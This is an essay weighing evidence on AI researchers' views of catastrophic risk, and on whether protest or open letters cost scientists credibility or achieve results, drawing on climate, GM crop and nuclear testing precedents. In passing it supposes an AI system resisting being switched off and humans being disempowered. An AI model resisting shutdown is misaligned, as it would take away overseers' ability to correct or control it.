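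An answer could receive up to three labels, so the percentages in the full list add up to about 137. "Existential risk" applies to 3.4 percent of the 3,718 answers, or about 126, and "alignment and control" applies to 4.0 percent. Together they cover between 4.0 and 7.4 percent of respondents, depending on how many answers received both labels.

Some related labels are hard to separate from these. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which the team labelled "disempowerment" (1.0 percent). AI Impacts had counted permanent disempowerment together with extinction. Another respondent wrote that AGI was approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety", which the team labelled "safety" (1.6 percent). A further 2.0 percent mentioned advanced AI. All five labels together give at most 12 percent, and probably less because the labels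 overlap and some answers were too vague to count as fear of losing control.

Elsewhere, O'Donovan and colleagues did combine related labels, reporting that nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. But when they stressed how rare existential risk was, they compared its 3 percent with single labels, such as malicious use at 11 percent and misinformation at 9 percent. More respondents also named hype (5.1 percent) than existential risk. Combining related labels on both sides would mean comparing 25 percent with something between 4 and 12 percent. Their main finding would still hold, because worries about what people do with AI would remain much more common than worries about what AI might do by itself. But worry about losing control of AI is more common than the 3 percent figure implies.

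### Who replies, and who signs

Every survey in the table relied on volunteers, and most people who were invited did not respond. Those who respond may differ from those who don't, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume that this happened to some extent in their survey. It is hard to guess which way this would skew the results, because researchers who are afraid of AI may be eager to respond, but so may researchers who are tired of hearing about extinction.

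The effect of uneven response rates depends on the size of the result. Suppose that 380 out of 1,000 researchers favour a slowdown, and that supporters are twice as likely as the others to answer a survey. If 20 percent of supporters and 10 percent of the others reply, the survey gets 76 responses in favour and 62 from everyone else. The published result would be 55 percent in favour, although the true share is 38 percent. In general, if a share *s* of respondents hold a view, and people with that view are *r* times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

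The table applies this to three results. The 55 percent is an invented stand-in for "more than half".

| Result | Reported share | True share if holders of the view are twice as likely to reply | True share if they are half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk is the main worry (UCL) | 3.4% | 1.7% | 6.6% |
| Slow or stop frontier development (2026) | 55% | 38% | 71% |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophe (Field) | 78% | 64% | 88% |

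The UCL finding is reliable because existential risk would remain a rare answer even if the sample were badly skewed. Field's majority would also hold, although with only 111 replies, chance alone could move his figure by about eight points either way. The 2026 majority of 55 percent is the least secure, since the true share would fall below half if supporters were only about 22 percent more likely than others to reply. A published response rate is most needed for this result, which also matters most to the campaigners.

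The choice of respondents has an even larger effect. In February 2026, ahead of a conference on the subject, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25 percent, five times that of the AI Impacts respondents. The safety and existential risk group has thought about the question for longer, but many entered the field because they were already worried, and the survey can't show how much each factor contributes to their higher estimate.

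The same caution applies to expert panels. *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), from the University of Queensland, describes a study that the university ran with MIT FutureTech, involving 272 experts from the AI industry, academia, government and the community. It was a Delphi study, in which a panel typically answers in rounds and sees a summary of the group's views between them. The experts rated a list of risks under two scenarios, and MIT Sloan reported that the ratings put the catastrophic risks far above the usual thresholds for tolerable risk. A panel like this can produce more considered judgements than a mass email does, but this one was not designed to measure what share of AI researchers agree.

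Signature lists on open letters have the same selection problem as surveys, and they also record only the people who said yes, whereas even a survey with a poor response rate records those who replied and said no. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, agreed but feared for their job, disliked one sentence, or never seen it. The list therefore shows that at least that many people were willing to sign, but not how many people agree or disagree.

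Calculating what share of researchers signed a statement also requires knowing how many could have signed. There is no such count for the pause letter, because sign-up was open, and the extinction statement's list depended on whom the organisers approached as well as on who agreed. "Pacing the Frontier" comes closest to allowing the calculation, because only employees of certain companies could sign. Even so, Andrew Trask's figure that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff signed doesn't mean that 90 percent of the company's researchers disagreed.

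### Loud voices and unread arguments

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from their results that "a few powerful voices" dominate the public debate with extreme promises and threats, and that journalists and politicians hear too little from ordinary researchers, whose worries resemble the public's. They draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea that people who work directly on a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed. On this view, a very confident prediction of doom or paradise suggests that the speaker doesn't work directly on the technology.

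The complaint is about company leaders who promise miracles as much as campaigners who predict extinction, and David Krueger would probably agree with the criticism of the leaders. MacKenzie's idea also fits some of the campaigners badly, since Jacob Coxon trained frontier models and Evan Hubinger still studies them. Uncertainty can support the campaigners' case, because Krueger's argument for stopping is that nobody knows how to build these systems safely.

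To show that the campaigners are unrepresentative, their critics would have to ask a broad sample of researchers about the campaigners' actual claims and find that most reject them. Asking researchers for their single greatest worry can't show this. Few doctors might name fire as their greatest worry about their hospital, but that wouldn't mean they thought the fire inspector was exaggerating. To show that warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns, critics would also need to measure how much coverage each concern gets and whether the others lose out when extinction gets more. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign of such crowding out in public opinion.

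Defenders of the campaigners reply that many AI researchers have never studied the arguments, so their lack of alarm is weak evidence. A researcher can be excellent at making image recognition faster without having considered whether a system might resist being switched off. The main evidence that many researchers haven't studied the arguments is Field's 21 percent figure. He also found that the least concerned participants were the least familiar with the concepts involved.

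That pattern may arise because learning the arguments makes people worried, or because worried people look for the arguments. A researcher may also know the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. The reply would be much stronger if an experiment gave half of a random sample of researchers the best arguments on both sides and found months later that this half had become more worried than the rest. The little evidence that exists gives the reply little support. None of the ten self-described experts at Soares's Harvard event raised their estimate of the risk after hearing him. Ignorance also can't explain every sceptic, because Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Emily Bender know the arguments well and still reject them.

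Each camp also uses researchers' opinions in a way that conflicts with its own position. Campaigners quote AI researchers' median estimate of 5 percent as expert opinion, but if most of these researchers know too little about catastrophic risk for their calm to count, their estimate shouldn't count for much either. The book's website says that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone should be "an obvious cause for extreme alarm". That may be right, but only if the 5 percent is a sound estimate and not a number that respondents gave without much thought.

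The UCL team criticises AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and Karanam writes that the value of researchers' views doesn't lie in their predictive power. Yet the team offers the finding that only 3 percent name extinction as "a corrective" to AI safety's focus on long-term risks. If researchers can't foresee what AI will do, that finding describes their opinions but is very little evidence of whether the campaigners are right.

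## Does activism cost researchers their credibility?

Campaigners quote AI researchers because scientists are among the most trusted people in society. A researcher who joins a march may lose some of that trust. Members of the public might stop believing her. Officials and colleagues, who can shut her out of meetings and committees, might stop taking her seriously. Her judgement might also suffer, because it is hard to weigh evidence fairly when it counts against a cause she has publicly supported for years, and others may notice the change before she does. These effects can occur separately. For example, a famous professor could keep the public's trust but lose her colleagues'.

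### The case against looking like an activist

Some of the harshest warnings come from people who share the protesters' fear. *Don't Associate AI Safety With Activism*, a post on LessWrong, is by someone who supports PauseAI's goal and likes the members they have met. It argues that people increasingly associate activists with wrecking artworks, blocking roads and lying about opponents, and so conclude that activists care more about their cause than about the truth. PauseAI does none of these things, but its slogans and pickets resemble those of groups that do. According to the post, the public will therefore distrust PauseAI, and then the whole argument that AI is dangerous.

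The post offers no evidence for any of these steps, though surveys could test each one. The last step is the most doubtful, since people can dislike protesters and still listen to a professor who wasn't at the protest.

Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, argued that protesting too early can backfire. He drew on research suggesting that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and best of all on the first attempt. A failed attempt leaves them better informed and harder to persuade. In his account, protests grow when each one encourages more hesitant people to join the next, but this growth can't start if hardly anyone has heard of the danger. The protest then becomes many people's introduction to the subject, and they remember "those crazy fringe protestors".

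Ruthenis still wanted the public to hear about AI risk, but from newspapers, podcasts and comedians first. His argument depended on most people having no opinion about AI risk, which was more plausible in February 2025 than it is now. Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI should slow down, so a march is less likely to be the first they hear of the problem, though they may still dislike the marchers.

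One reply to both posts is that silence also damages credibility. Supporters of the hunger strikes argued that people who predict extinction but carry on as usual look insincere. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* describes someone who warns of an approaching asteroid but still finds time to argue about zoning, which makes people wonder "how real can the asteroid be?" The essay uses this comparison to discourage AI safety figures from commenting on other causes, but the same reasoning would count against a researcher who never raises the alarm in public.

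Another reply is that neutrality is also a stance. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, summarise the view of many philosophers that science can't be free of values. A climate scientist chooses whether to stress what her field agrees on or what it doesn't know, and either choice affects what her audience will support. An AI researcher who says nothing and keeps improving models also affects the outcome. This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect neutrality, but it doesn't show that audiences will react to a blockade as they would to a lecture. Experiments are needed to test that.

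### What the public thinks of scientists who take sides

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University invented a climate scientist called Dave Wilson. They showed his biography and one of his Facebook posts to 1,235 American adults, a figure from Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Each person saw one of six versions of the post, which *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) lists:

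- a recent scientific finding
- the risks and impacts of climate change
- the pros and cons of several policies
- a general call for action
- a call to limit carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations
- a call to build more nuclear power stations

Wilson's credibility fell only when he recommended nuclear power. The controversy over nuclear power explains this better than the press release's conclusion that Americans object when a scientist endorses a specific position. The coal proposal was just as specific and did not lower his credibility.

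The experiment was also a mild test of advocacy. A co-author pointed out in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* (The Conversation) that Wilson was an older white man, that he said nothing partisan, and that a Facebook post is easy to ignore. Participants rated all six posts as more scientific than political. Conservatives found Wilson less credible than other participants did, whether or not he advocated anything.

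*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) directly tested whether controversy affects credibility, using a sample of 2,453 American adults. Dr Wilson appeared again, as the writer of a newspaper article on one of four topics. He gave only the facts, added a mild proposal, or added a contentious one. For flu, the mild proposal was a law requiring signs about hand washing, and the contentious one was a law requiring yearly flu shots for everybody. The table shows how each proposal changed his credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with giving only the facts. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

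| Topic | Mild proposal | Contentious proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

Advocacy raised Wilson's credibility in three cases and lowered it in one, when he advocated nuclear power stations. The buttons on the rating scale were mislabelled, but in the same way for every group. Since the effect depended on what he asked for, different demands may also affect AI researchers' credibility differently. Calling for a general slowdown, which is popular in polls, might do no damage. Advocating David Krueger's plan to get rid of advanced chip factories could lower their credibility, as nuclear power did Wilson's.

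### Scientists who march or get arrested

Sitting in a road is much more confrontational than writing an article, but Ronald Friedman found that civil disobedience did not reduce an environmental scientist's credibility with university students (reported in Reynolds 2024, *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility?*). The students also saw a greater risk to humanity when the scientist had broken the law than when the scientist had only urged people to act. This gives some support to the idea that audiences judge how serious a danger is by what the person warning them does about it.

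*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) reports a larger test, conducted with 2,856 American adults in October 2024. Participants read a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling, either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In some versions only ordinary citizens took part, while in others an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, either endorsed the protest or joined it.

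Trust in environmental scientists in general was much the same in every version. The data were about 38 times as likely if Fraser's involvement had no effect on that trust as if it had one. Participants trusted Fraser about equally whether he endorsed the protest or joined it, and perhaps slightly more if he joined. His involvement also did not increase support for the activists, opposition to drilling or donations to climate groups. Dablander and colleagues warned scientists not to overestimate their influence.

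The finding about Fraser offers limited reassurance, because the experiment could not show whether endorsing the protest reduced trust in him. People who read the version without him could not rate him, so the experiment compared only how people rated him when he joined the protest and when he endorsed it. Just 29 percent of those who read about him mentioned a scientist when they described the story, so many may barely have noticed him.

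*Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists' Activism* compares activist scientists with non-activist ones and reports some loss of credibility for the activists. In a study of 491 people, participants rated a scientist who engaged in conventional activism as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who communicated science to the public, though no less persuasive. In a second study, of 636 people, participants also rated a scientist who practised civil disobedience as less competent and more hypocritical than one who only taught and did research.

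Perhaps scientists lose a little credibility by becoming activists, and whether they endorse a protest or join it matters less. Friedman's results don't fit this neatly, but his participants were all students. *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*, a 2026 review by Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, describes the research as often yielding "divergent findings", so the size of the effect, and even its existence, remains uncertain.

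### When the stance is partisan

The clearest evidence of damage comes from an experiment on a political endorsement. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021 and told half of them about the endorsement. The other half read about the journal's new visual design.

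Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. About 23 percent of the Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 37 percent of those who had read about the design. Biden supporters trusted the journal only slightly more than before, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

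Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in *Nature* as those who were sure it had made one. If the same is true of individuals, a researcher with a reputation for neutrality has the most to lose from a first political statement, because people expect it less than they expect another march from a well-known campaigner.

Pausing AI development is not yet a partisan cause, since both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders have backed restrictions, but researchers could make it look like one. *You're an AI Expert, Not an Influencer* warns that off-topic political posts give opponents an easy excuse to ignore the poster's views on AI, and then those of other people in AI safety. By this reasoning, a researcher at a rally risks more by commenting on the president than by demanding that companies stop training models.

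### Why AI is different from climate change

None of these experiments involved an AI researcher, and there are good reasons to expect different results for one. Dr Wilson had nothing to gain from climate change, whereas a researcher who warns about AI may own shares in the frontier AI company that employs her. Beall and colleagues review evidence that people trust a speaker less when the speaker seems self-interested, and can trust a speaker more for arguing against their own interests. One earlier study found that the public trusted university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones.

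An AI researcher's finances could hurt or help her credibility. Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked most of his family's wealth to remain free to criticise OpenAI, should be more believable than an executive who signs a letter the company helped write. Academics can face suspicion too. The AI safety donors who invested early in Anthropic include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If one of them funds a professor's work, a critic can use the connection against her even if she has never owned shares in an AI company.

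Climate scientists also agree far more than AI researchers do. Zhang's questionnaire gave the share who accept that climate change is real and caused by people as 97 percent, so a listener who distrusts one climate scientist can hear the same thing from nearly any other. AI researchers have no such consensus about extinction, and a journalist can easily find a distinguished sceptic. Listeners then have to decide which expert to believe, and a reputation for activism might determine their choice. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about such dangers, commented on Ruthenis's post that the best messenger in its research seemed to be a leading AI professor on a trusted media channel. If so, AI campaigners depend heavily on the credibility of a few individuals. The founder nevertheless thought that groups such as PauseAI did more good than harm.

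### Officials

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht worries more about policymakers than about the public. He wrote that senior officials in the Trump administration were watching where AI safety money went and readily dismissed advice they could link to the field's major funders. He expected a protest movement to make this worse, because serious organisations could become associated with "perceived crackpot protesters". He argued that most officials know little about the field, so they would judge all of it by its most visible members.

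His account of the officials is plausible, but it is only one commentator's report, and it concerns funding. It doesn't show that a minister has ever turned a researcher away for joining a protest march.

Campaigners report more encouraging experiences. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings with British parliamentarians of several parties between late 2024 and May 2025. About a third sat in the House of Commons, about a third in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She works for ControlAI, which is open about its demand for a ban when it briefs both British lawmakers and members of Congress. Evidently, some politicians will meet campaigners who make radical demands. But ControlAI mostly lobbies, so its access is weak evidence of how politicians treat people who protest.

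*Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is more relevant because its author both joined a protest and met congressional staff. The meetings were hard to evaluate but seemed to go fairly well, and the staff asked useful questions. For comparison, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes a governance researcher's similar meetings. Some staffers sent him their working drafts, and their introductions led to meetings with two members of Congress. These are stronger signs of trust than a pleasant conversation, though both accounts are self-assessments.

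Krueger spoke at the San Francisco march in March 2026 and sat on a Senate panel the following month. Marching clearly didn't prevent the invitation, but it came from Sanders, who already sympathised. A better test would be to send congressional offices the same briefing from researchers with similar records, mention a protest in only half of the letters, and compare the number of replies. Without a test like this, nobody can say how much marching reduces a researcher's access.

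### Colleagues

There is better evidence that scientists fear their colleagues' disapproval. In 2018, Messling and colleagues interviewed 47 climate experts in Britain and the United States, most of them climate researchers. They worried about appearing biased mainly because they could lose the trust of other scientists, who review their papers and decide whose work is sound. One said that a scientist needs support to succeed, "at least initially", which is a reason for doctoral students to worry more than professors.

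In Eos's *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*, Kotcher said that scientific institutions put "a lot of normative pressure" on anything that looks like advocacy. *The role of gender in peer-group perceptions of climate scientists' media statements* notes that losing credibility is a particular concern for women, who already face greater obstacles in science.

Interviews can show that scientists have this fear, but not how often it comes true. There seems to be no comparable study of how AI researchers regard colleagues who protest. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have remained eminent while campaigning, but they had already won the Turing Award, so their experience is a poor guide for someone applying for a first academic job. The dismissals at OpenAI show that company researchers can lose their jobs in disputes over what they tell outsiders, but those researchers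 had not taken part in marches.

### Does a cause distort judgement?

One of Messling and colleagues' interviewees thought that when someone is an activist, "passions are involved, and you've lost your objectivity", though that person could still do valid science. Others worried about scientists who present unsettled questions as settled to spur action. Peer review catches some bias in published papers, but interviews and speeches at rallies are not peer reviewed.

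AI campaigners face an extra difficulty because their subject changes quickly. Leicht pointed out that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Members may see a change of demand as betrayal, so a researcher who has led chants for one policy could find it awkward to announce that she now prefers another. Ruthenis raised a different danger. He thought AI companies were exaggerating their progress to attract investors, and that people who feared AI were especially likely to believe them, "transmuting the hype into despair".

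These are reasons to suspect a problem, but there is no direct evidence that activism has made any AI researcher's judgement worse. Campaigners' higher estimates of the danger don't prove it, since many were worried before they started campaigning. A fair test would record researchers' forecasts about checkable events, such as when models will pass a certain benchmark, before and after some of them took up activism. If the activists' forecasts became less accurate than those of similar colleagues, activism would be a likely reason.

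The test should also apply to researchers who stay at their companies and say nothing. A researcher who owns a lot of company stock and has friends on the next project also has reasons to favor a particular conclusion, and she never has to defend it in public. Some of the climate scientists also suspected that colleagues who complain of bias may just dislike what the research implies.

### Can some march while others advise?

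A movement could limit all of these harms by having some researchers protest while others stay away from rallies and advise governments. Transformer gives the British campaign against slavery as a model because it combined pressure on lawmakers with growing popular support. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* reports that pairing technical experts with policy experts worked especially well in meetings.

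Protest can help a researcher who wants to persuade the public but hurt one who advises government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people hear a researcher and 10 percent believe her. If joining a march doubles her audience but reduces the share who believe her to 8 percent, she convinces 16,000 people instead of 10,000. An adviser to one minister gains nothing from a larger audience, and the same proportional loss of trust would reduce her influence by a fifth. The adviser may also do better by offering several options. Messling and colleagues cite research suggesting that climate scientists can gain trust when they present policies as choices rather than as orders.

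Having some researchers protest while others advise protects the advisers only if distrust of the protesters doesn't spread to them. Dablander and colleagues found no spread from Fraser to other environmental scientists. Zhang, however, found that *Nature*'s endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally, by 0.13 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.16 for impartiality. These drops were about 15 and 25 percent as large as those for *Nature* itself. An adviser to a Republican senator therefore has more reason to worry about a colleague who endorses a Democrat than about one who joins a march.

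Leicht doubts that officials will distinguish advisers from protesters when the same donors fund both. Separate funding would help, as would advisers saying plainly where they disagree with the protesters. This division of work also requires some researchers to take on the less respectable job of protesting. If they all refuse in order to protect their credibility, the marches will have no one with a research record.

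## Does protest achieve anything that letters do not?

Researchers have a reason to risk their credibility on a march only if marching can achieve something that signing a letter can't. Letters attract far more supporters than marches do, and more prominent ones. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" far outnumber the participants in any single march.

A letter can set out pages of policy, far more than the six or so words that fit on a placard. But organisers of letters often leave out the detail, because each specific request drives away signatories, and the powerful ones tend to drop out first. People willing to spend a Saturday protesting are less easily put off by a specific demand, and some come because of it, as Robin Sloan did in July. Stop the AI Race asks chief executives whether they would pause if every other major company did, which is more precise than anything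 in the 2023 extinction statement.

Letters and protests also reach different audiences. A letter mainly influences people who recognise the signatories, such as ministers, journalists and other researchers. A picket outside Anthropic confronts the people who train Claude as they arrive for work, and nearly everyone else learns of it from the news. Editors seldom cover a letter again after it comes out, but protesters can return the next month, and they give photographers a subject. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a national poll for the Associated Press, and the Winnipeg Free Press ran the story with a picture of a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall.

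Protesters don't control how the media portray them, though. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) found that media framing and activists' tactics were both associated with how people judged climate activists. Those judgements were associated with how far people would support climate action that required some personal sacrifice.

In principle, protest is better than letters for recruitment, because marchers meet each other and signatories usually don't. A little evidence comes from Britain, where the research group Social Change Lab commissioned three surveys of about 2,000 people each during a wave of illegal climate protests in April 2022. The group's report, *Disruptive climate protests in the UK*, found that the share of people willing to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7 to 11.3 percent. After correction for the number of tests, the underlying change was only marginally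 significant (p = 0.09), and people who say they might join a protest may not do so.

### What a costly signal tells an outsider

Protest can be a costly signal, an act that reveals something about a person because someone without that quality would find it too hard to imitate. Signing a letter is easy for most people, so they sign for all sorts of reasons. Moshe Vardi signed the pause letter while disagreeing with almost every line. Far fewer people would spend a day in the rain outside Anthropic for a demand they thought was wrong.

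At a hypothetical company, 30 percent of the researchers are deeply worried about extinction. Ninety percent of the worried researchers sign a letter, but so do 40 percent of the others, some out of politeness and some because they want more regulation of chatbots. Later, 10 percent of the worried researchers join a march, along with 0.5 percent of the others. The table shows the chance that a particular researcher is deeply worried, as calculated by an outsider who knows these rates.

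| What the researcher did | Chance that the researcher is deeply worried |
|---|---|
| Signed the letter | 49% |
| Did not sign | 7% |
| Joined the march | 90% |
| Stayed at home | 28% |

An outsider can therefore learn a lot from a march about the people who go, but almost nothing about those who stay home, because the outsider's estimate for them barely moves from 30 percent. Low turnout doesn't prove that researchers are calm. The outsider learns less from the letter about any one signatory's convictions but more about the staff as a whole, provided that everyone saw it and felt free to sign.

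A chief executive might reasonably care more about researchers who march than about those who sign letters. Someone who has made one sacrifice by marching may make another, such as resigning, and a few resignations from an important team could hurt the company. But protest can influence executives this way only if researchers take part, and few have marched so far.

### What disruption does to public opinion

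AI protests have been too small for anyone to measure their effect on the public, so the evidence has to come from other movements. Much of it concerns the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical groups change the level of support for its moderate ones. Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term, studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). He argued that the rise of more radical black organisations had led white donors to give more to moderate ones.

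In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposes new oil and gas projects, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway that circles London. Its members climbed the gantries above the road, often only one or two to a gantry. Social Change Lab had learned the dates in advance. It had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the campaign and 1,415 of them again in the ten days or so after it ended.

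Support for Friends of the Earth, a much milder environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. More tellingly, people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and to identify with it more (p = 0.004). Two of the researchers and other colleagues later published the study in *Nature Sustainability* as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024).

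A United Nations climate summit, COP27, took place at the same time and could also explain the change. Social Change Lab replied that the summit should have raised support for climate policies too, but growing awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth and not with support for those policies. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because people who followed the environmental news that fortnight might have heard more about both groups and warmed to the more moderate one. The missing link with policy support is also awkward for the protesters, who presumably cared more about cutting oil than about the popularity of Friends of the Earth. If anything, greater awareness went with slightly lower support for climate policies, and there were signs that people who were already unsympathetic had become more so.

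Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They ran six experiments, with 3,399 participants according to Psyciencia, on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants supported movements less when they used more extreme actions, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less. The later experiments suggested that this was because people thought the extreme actions immoral, and so felt less connected to the activists and identified with them less.

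Extreme tactics reduced support even among people likely to sympathize with the cause. Conservatives who read about anti-abortion activists blocking a clinic entrance supported the movement less, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Stop AI also blocks entrances. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, however, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they believed it would win public support.

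The two findings are compatible because they concern different groups. Feinberg and his colleagues asked what people thought of the movement that blocked the road, and Social Change Lab asked about a group that hadn't blocked anything. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, with 2,772 people, that tested both effects at once. In the first, participants read about one animal rights group and then another. Some participants read that the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins, and others read that it blocked traffic and doused meat lorries with blood and entrails. The description of the second group was always the same.

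When the first group used the radical tactics, its average support was 2.99 instead of 3.94, while the second group's was 5.25 instead of 5.01. The radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate one gained. In an experiment with climate groups, the moderate group also gained support, and participants became more willing to attend its events or sign its petition. Disruption can therefore help a movement whose moderate groups do the negotiating, although the people who take the risks lose support.

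In these experiments, the radical group's tactics affected support for the moderate group far more than its aims, which had little effect. If the same is true of AI, chaining a door shut might make a pause look moderate, but politely proposing to dismantle the world's chip factories will not.

Other studies fit this account fairly well. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports one experiment on a dispute over university catering, in which the moderates gained, and another on fracking, in which the radicals lost. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies in which disruptive tactics turned people against the activists, with no evidence that the wider cause suffered. In the table, a dash means that the comparison did not include that outcome.

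| Study | People | The disruptive group | The moderate group | The cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The activist's dilemma* | 3,399 in six experiments | Lost support | – | Lost support in five of six |
| Simpson and colleagues | 2,772 in two experiments | Lost support | Gained support | – |
| Dasch and colleagues | 485 and 455 | Lost support in the second | Gained support in the first | – |
| Anthropocene Magazine | 178 students and 511 British adults | Alienated people | – | No evidence of a loss |
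| *Disruptive climate protests in the UK* | Three surveys of about 2,000 | 18% backed the protests, 56% opposed them | – | No loss of support |
| Social Change Lab, M25 | 1,415, before and after | – | Gained support | No significant link |

Feinberg and colleagues found damage to the cause itself in their experiments, but surveys of real protests did not show it. James Ozden, who worked on the M25 study, offers one possible explanation in a critique of the experiments. He argues that everyone in *Feinberg et al., 2020* read about a protest, whether it was mild or extreme, but in real life far more people hear about the extreme one.

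His argument depends on whether an extreme protest wins over fewer people than a mild one or loses supporters. Suppose 100,000 people hear of a march and it wins over two in every 1,000, a gain of 200 supporters. If a million people hear of a blockade and it wins over only one in every 1,000, it gains 1,000. But if the blockade loses one supporter for every 1,000 people who hear of it, the cause loses 1,000 supporters, and more publicity would increase the loss. The experiments compared extreme protests with milder ones, so a lower score for the extreme protest doesn't show whether it gained or lost supporters.

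AI campaigners may not get any such benefit yet. After the M25 protests, 92 percent of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. That is probably an overestimate, but no AI protest group is nearly as well known. Social Change Lab itself suggested that the effect may work best in large movements, where people can tell the radicals from the moderates. Voters who have never heard of PauseAI can't find it reasonable by comparison with Stop AI, and those who have heard of both may not realise that they are separate organisations.

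### Crops and bombs

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops got something close to a moratorium. Greenpeace obstructed early shipments of American GM soya in 1996, and activists later pulled up trial crops in several countries. British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own brands. The European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, and in June 1999 five governments declared that they would block approvals until there were stricter rules. The following month, 28 Greenpeace activists, led by a member of the House of Lords, attacked a field of GM maize in Norfolk. They were tried for criminal damage and, unlike Wynd Kaufmyn, were acquitted by the jury.

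In *Go Mobilize?* (2023), Charlie Harrison studied this campaign as a guide for people who want to pause AI. He concluded, encouragingly for them, that public opinion and regulation can both shift within about three years, helped by events that the protesters did not cause. The most important of these was probably the British government's admission in March 1996 that people had most likely caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The admission taught Europeans to distrust official assurances about food, although it had nothing to do with genetic modification.

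The attack on Hugging Face could play a similar part for AI, and it is more relevant to the campaigners' argument than infected beef was to GM crops. In other respects, the comparison makes the campaigners' prospects look better than they are. A supermarket could stop selling GM food at little cost because ordinary food was available, and shoppers could put pressure on it by going elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have no ordinary product to sell instead. The moratorium was also limited to Europe, and farmers in the Americas kept planting GM crops throughout. Europeans who simply didn't want to eat GM food could still count it as a victory, but a halt on one continent can't satisfy someone who fears that a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone.

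The campaign against nuclear testing is a better precedent for researchers, because scientists were central to it and its demand was international. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling drafted an appeal for an agreement to stop nuclear tests, with help from the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. Pauling and his wife, Ava Helen, then collected signatures abroad, and in January 1958 they gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists.

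Pauling's petition made one request and relied on the signatories' expertise, since most people could not judge for themselves whether fallout was dangerous. It was also much riskier than an online petition is today. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling and demanded the names of those who had helped him collect signatures. He refused, risking prosecution for contempt.

Meanwhile a public movement was growing. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, began in 1957 with newspaper advertisements and later held rallies. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth and measured the radioactive strontium in them, which gave parents a reason to care about a technical dispute. On 1 November 1961 an estimated 50,000 women in about 60 American cities demonstrated under the name Women Strike for Peace. In April 1962 Pauling himself picketed the White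 House, and the next evening he attended President Kennedy's dinner there for Nobel laureates.

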